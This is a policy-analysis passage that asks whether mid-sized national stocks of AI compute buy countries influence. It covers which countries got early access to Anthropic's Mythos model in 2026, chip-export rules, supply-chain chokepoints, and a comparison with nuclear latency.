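If a government only wants more data centres in the country, subsidies may be the wrong way to get them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a project that can get power quickly will usually earn enough without public money. They recommend faster permits and a better-managed queue for grid connections, and cite industry insiders who say that two-thirds of data centres' requests for power are withdrawn when developers have to pay to stay in the queue. Hiring a few more planning officials would cost a government far less than a year's delay costs the owner of a single site.

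## Evidence on whether middle-tier compute buys influence

National computing power that costs more than it earns could still be worth having if it made foreign governments and AI developers treat its owner better. Events in 2026 give little reason to expect this. In June, Anthropic offered its restricted Mythos model to organisations in several countries that have no known large cluster of AI chips. A month earlier, the government of Singapore, a data-centre hub, had told parliament that it had no direct access to the model.

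### What counts as influence

A state has influence when another party grants it something that party would otherwise have refused, such as early access to a new model, better terms for buying chips, an exemption from a restriction that binds others, or a part in writing rules and designing safety tests. Outsiders can sometimes observe these outcomes.

Researchers cannot observe whether a country would have been refused the same terms without its compute. If Washington lets every ally buy chips freely, an ally with 100,000 accelerators gets good terms because of the alliance rather than its compute. The best substitute is to compare countries that differ in compute but are otherwise alike, or to follow one country whose treatment changes while its chips stay the same.

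This definition covers only part of what political scientists mean by power. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) draws on Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to shape the framework in which others act without giving them orders. A state with such power may never have to ask for anything. But if a middle power had it, some rules or safety tests should follow that state's preferences where those preferences differ from Washington's, and outsiders could look for such cases.

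### Why there is no good statistical study

No published statistical study appears to link national compute to any of these outcomes. One obstacle to such a study is government secrecy. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked a British minister whether AISI, the government's testing institute, had received the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A researcher therefore could not compile a full list of the models Britain received early, even though Britain is the country best known for such access.

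Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The US government controls exports of many advanced chips and tends to favour governments it trusts. Those governments would probably have more compute and earlier access to models even if the compute did not help them get that access.

There are also few countries to compare. Suppose a researcher sorts middle powers into two equal groups by compute and counts how many in each get early access. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly

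n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

countries, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that get access. If compute raised the share from 30 to 60 percent, the study would need about 40 countries in each group, probably more than there are middle powers. With 20 in each, it could reliably detect only a jump to about 70 percent. The real position is worse, because the decisions are not independent. Anthropic chose partners in many countries at once, and a single letter from the Commerce Department cut them all off.

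A good study would record when each country got access to each model, including requests that failed. It would measure compute by where it is, who owns it and how much of it the government has reserved, and it would account for alliances, market size, chip supply, testing staff and ties to China. It would also need changes in compute unrelated to diplomacy. For example, two similar countries might plan data centres at the same time, and one might open a year late because an electrical transformer did not arrive. If the country that opened on time then got better treatment, compute would be a plausible reason.

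### Who got Mythos early

Until someone does such a study, the evidence consists of cases. The table gives the most likely cause of each outcome and the best rival explanation.

| Case | Outcome in 2026 | Likely cause | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Tested Mythos in April | A large, skilled testing institute | Close intelligence ties with Washington |
| Singapore | No direct access in May | Little that Anthropic needed from it | Its use of Chinese technology |
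| Netherlands | On the reported list of partner countries in June | Alliance with the United States | Its monopoly on advanced chip-printing machines |
| Taiwan | Not named on that list | Unclear | The list is incomplete |
| South Korea | Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom gained access in June | Many people depend on their products | Its position in memory chips |
| All partner countries | Access for about 150 organisations | The harm an attack on them could do | Alliances with the United States |
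| Organisations exempted on 26 June | Access to Mythos 5 restored | American organisations with critical infrastructure | Trust in their security |

Britain and Singapore make the most useful comparison. Britain has more compute in total, but Singapore has nearly twice as much per inhabitant. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Britain's AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Singapore's parliament on 5 May that his government had no direct access. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports that he also warned against assuming that Singapore would always get frontier models early.

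Singapore also has an AI safety institute, but Britain's AI Security Institute is unusually large, with £360 million of public money and about 100 employees drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined. They report these gaps to the developers, who try to fix them, so developers get something useful in return for early access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the institute published six days after Anthropic announced the model, found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

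£360 million would pay for about 25,000 H100-equivalents at the construction cost of Stargate UAE. That would raise Britain's share of world compute from 1.2 to 1.3 percent. This increase seems unlikely to have impressed Anthropic as much as the testers did.

Britain probably got Mythos for testing in April because of the size and reputation of its AI institute. Being a close American ally with an AI institute was not enough, since Australia and Canada belong to the same intelligence-sharing group as Britain and have their own institutes, but did not get the model. This is an inference from one decision by one company.

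Anthropic announced a second, wider round of access on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). About 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would get Mythos once they met Anthropic's security requirements. The company had looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Countries thus gained access largely through the companies and agencies based there.

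Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) lists 14 of the countries named in a Financial Times report: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Australia, Italy and South Korea are Phillips-Robins and colleagues' three examples of American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips. Singapore and the UAE are not on the list, but either could be among the partner countries still unnamed, of which there are at least two.

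The list matches American alliances much more closely than it matches compute. Eleven of the 14 countries are American treaty allies, and New Zealand is a close intelligence partner. The other two are India and Switzerland. India has a very large software industry, and Business Today reports that Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and the government's cyber response team were to get the model.

A shortage of chips may have delayed this expansion. According to ORF Middle East, the White House had blocked an earlier plan to increase the number of organisations from about 50 to 120, citing national security and the availability of compute. A country might therefore have gained access sooner by offering Anthropic spare chips, which is perhaps the most direct way to exchange compute for access. No report mentions such an offer. The country would also have had to persuade Anthropic, and probably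 the White House, that its data centre could protect the weights from spies.

### The cut-off and Britain's lost access

Ten days after the announcement, the Commerce Department's order cut off every foreign user. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. When Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, it exempted only approved organisations, none of them a foreign government. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes these organisations as major American firms and government agencies.

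The episode shows that British expertise, Dutch chip machines and Korean memory were all insufficient at that moment, but it cannot show which asset is worth most, since every middle power got the same answer. South Korea's early access may even have contributed to the order. *From PGP to Mythos* reports that American officials became alarmed when Anthropic gave Mythos to a Korean telecom company that they suspected of having ties to China. The company, widely reported to be SK Telecom, denies any such ties.

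The treatment of Britain changed again in the autumn. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, the first time it had bypassed Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra model around the same time (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official told Politico this was "because they're American companies" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

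By 11 October the White House had reversed the decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the reversal. The White House may also have changed course because the Americans had finished their own tests, since their stated aim was to be first.

Britain's stock of chips and the skill of its testers hardly changed in those weeks, so neither explains the loss or the recovery. Expertise can explain why developers wanted to work with the institute, but a developer's consent is no longer enough. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, a Next Web article citing CNBC, reports that the companies' partner lists now need government approval, although the White House says that participation is voluntary. The officials who approve the list may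 care little about an asset that is useful to Anthropic.

### Does hosting give a state a say?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the best-argued case for hosting. They argue that states providing the infrastructure will have a substantial say over safety evaluations, the values built into models and the permitted uses. They accept that a host does not automatically control the models in a foreign-owned data centre, and that developers' home countries have the first claim to set the rules. A government can also tax and inspect a data centre on its own soil. Ereli likewise advises countries with suitable land and energy to use data-centre hosting as negotiating leverage.

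If middle-tier compute buys influence, countries that host more of it should get better treatment than similar countries that host less, and a country's treatment should improve after a large site opens there. Host countries should also be able to set conditions on the models that run within their borders.

Hosts gain some control over sites, as India will over the supercomputer that G42 plans there. Evidence that they gain control over the models is harder to find. In the UAE, the largest prospective host, the American side set many of the conditions, including who may use the chips. Ereli similarly describes Washington as tying access to chips to political alignment in the 2025 Gulf agreements.

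The terms on which countries can buy chips do not correspond to how much computing they host, either. The American rule of January 2025, which never took full effect, put the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea in the group with few limits, and Singapore and the UAE in the group with caps. In November 2026 the United States imposed a new licence requirement on Singapore, while most middle powers could still buy without one. The UAE got much better terms in July, but mostly for reasons unrelated to computing.

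This evidence counts more strongly against small stocks of compute than against hosting compute in general. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write about states with "significant" domestic compute, and no middle power has more than about 2 percent of the world's total. The Center for a New American Security (2025) makes a similar claim about the nation that leads in deploying compute worldwide, which is the United States. A host with 10 percent might be treated quite differently, but nobody can tell yet, and its stock would no longer be middle-tier.

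The opposing view is that the influence credited to compute comes from expertise, markets and control of scarce supplies. If so, a country with one of these should have influence even if it has few chips. Britain's access in April and Korea's in June fit this prediction.

Expertise has probably influenced testing practice as well. The Star reports that Australia opened an AI security centre after a visit by the British institute's chief technology officer, and that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules similar to the British approach. In June the president signed an order that asks developers to let American agencies test models before release. RUSI notes that these agencies are to see a model before any other trusted partner, so Britain would get access after them even if the order drew on its approach.

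Market access matters most for influence over rules. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) observes that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. The European Union's AI Act applies to models sold there wherever the chips are, so its reach does not depend on gigafactories. The reason for the EU's early access to Mythos is less clear. Anthropic decided to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access around the end of May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The reason could be the EU's huge market, its twentieth of the world's compute, or the agency's role in protecting European networks.

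Joining an organisation is weaker evidence of a country's influence than getting a rule changed. The United States has brought 24 signatories into Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for AI. Members can take part in its discussions, but the United States convened it and sets much of its direction. A draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters and described by Brookings, would bar signatories from "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If the United States enforced such a condition, membership could reduce a middle power's freedom to organise with others.

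The evidence favours expertise and markets over small compute stocks as sources of influence, but the comparison is unfair because supporters of this view can choose among three possible causes and so explain almost any success after the fact. The view explains less well why Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, was not named among the countries offered Mythos, or why no asset secured an exemption in June.

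### Chokepoints as bargaining power

A chokepoint is a part of the supply chain that buyers cannot bypass. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 90 percent of those chips, by Ereli's figures, and South Korea leads in the fast memory that accelerators need. A data centre with 1 percent of the world's compute is not a chokepoint, because customers can usually move their work elsewhere.

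In June, Winter-Levy and two other Carnegie researchers argued for hosting. In October, the same three recommended chokepoints as useful in almost every possible future. But *The Future's Not Set*, an essay by guywj, argues that ASML has given the Netherlands almost no leverage and has attracted American pressure instead. The Dutch government blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China from 2019 and restricted some older ones in 2023, both times after American lobbying. Washington could press harder because it also has leverage over European security, finance and trade.

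A simple condition shows why a strong chokepoint can produce little influence. A threat to withhold something should change the other side's decision only if

p × H > C

where H is the harm it would suffer, p is the chance it gives to the threat being carried out, and C is the cost of giving in. For ASML, H is enormous, because American companies could not expand advanced chip production without its machines. But stopping deliveries would hurt ASML and invite retaliation, so p is close to zero.

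For a data-centre host, both the chance of causing a delay and the resulting loss are small. A one-year delay at a 100-megawatt site would cost its owner $543 million, so if the owner sees a 5 percent chance that the host will cause one, the expected loss is $27 million. The owner might pay for a new road or some local training to reduce that risk, but the risk will not persuade the Commerce Department to share a restricted model, since the department does not bear the loss.

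Taiwan offers some evidence that controlling a chokepoint can win a country favourable treatment without a threat. It has no defence treaty with the United States, yet the January 2025 rule placed it among 18 close partners with few limits on chip imports. Its position in the supply chain probably helped, since restricting exports to the island that makes the chips would have made little sense. But Taiwan also has friendly relations with Washington, and New Zealand got the same terms without a comparable position in the supply chain.

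guywj's remedy is for middle powers to pool their chokepoints and ask for access to frontier models in return. One proposed coalition would combine Dutch chip machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British talent. Existing data centres are not on the list. A pool would raise H and spread the retaliation among more countries, and it would cost far less than the $500 billion that Leicht estimates for an allied frontier project.

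The United States could still try to split the pool. If each of the seven members had an independent 90 percent chance of resisting American pressure, the chance that all seven would resist would be 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. The pool might survive losing Norway, but probably not the Netherlands. Brookings advises against using supply-chain positions to apply pressure at all, because that would invite a confrontation. It hopes both sides will be more restrained if they see more clearly how much they need each other.

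Any bargain would also have to last. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* discusses a deal in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps sharing its best AI. The essay points out that the United States might withdraw once its AI was strong enough that it no longer needed the allies. It proposes letting the allies destroy American data centres if that happened, but no American government seems likely to accept this. A more realistic deal would exchange each year's chips for that year's access to the AI, so that neither side had to trust the other for long.

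### The comparison with nuclear latency

Researchers have studied a similar question about nuclear technology for much longer. A state has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear weapon but has not done so, as with Japan, Germany and Brazil. Researchers usually measure latency by whether a state can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two ways to obtain material for a bomb. If this ability gives a state influence without a bomb, a stock of chips might give it influence without a frontier model.

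Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost Nuclear*, compiled a dataset of such facilities from 1939 to 2012. They found that 31 countries had gained the capacity to build nuclear weapons and that ten of them built the weapons. In their statistical test, other states were less likely to start military disputes with a latent state. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, also compared states statistically but found that latency brings few of the benefits associated with nuclear weapons and can bring burdens of its own.

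Fuhrmann's book *Influence without Arms* (2024), which adds case studies to the statistics, finds that nuclear latency strengthens deterrence and gives a state more influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races. In an extreme example of the danger, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025.

The results of these studies conflict, even though they had decades of data and a fairly clear measure of capability. States facing dangerous rivals have more reason to seek nuclear latency, so researchers struggle to separate the effects of latency from the effects of the rivalry. Anyone studying compute will face the same difficulty, with about two years of data and a measure that goes out of date every few months.

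The comparison with nuclear latency fails on the point that matters most for bargaining, the ability to make a credible threat. A state that could build a nuclear bomb can warn that it will do so if others attack or abandon it, and it might carry out that threat within months or a few years. A state with 24,000 accelerators cannot credibly threaten to build a frontier model, because its chips can do only about a twentieth of the work of one large American cluster. Although a bomb of 1945 design would still frighten a neighbour today, a model that matched the best of 2024 would no longer be impressive, because the frontier keeps advancing.

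The United States also has little reason to reward a middle power for not training a model, and its companies profit when that country buys more chips. By contrast, it has offered allies military protection partly to keep them from building nuclear weapons. A state with its own enrichment plants and uranium can also keep enriching without foreign help, while a middle power's chips come from American suppliers.

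The burdens of latency carry over to compute hubs better than the benefits do. A latent state worries others because of what it might build or pass on, and a compute hub worries Washington because its chips might end up in China or serve Chinese companies. Because of this worry, Washington imposed a licence requirement on Singapore in November 2026, but not on countries with far fewer chips.
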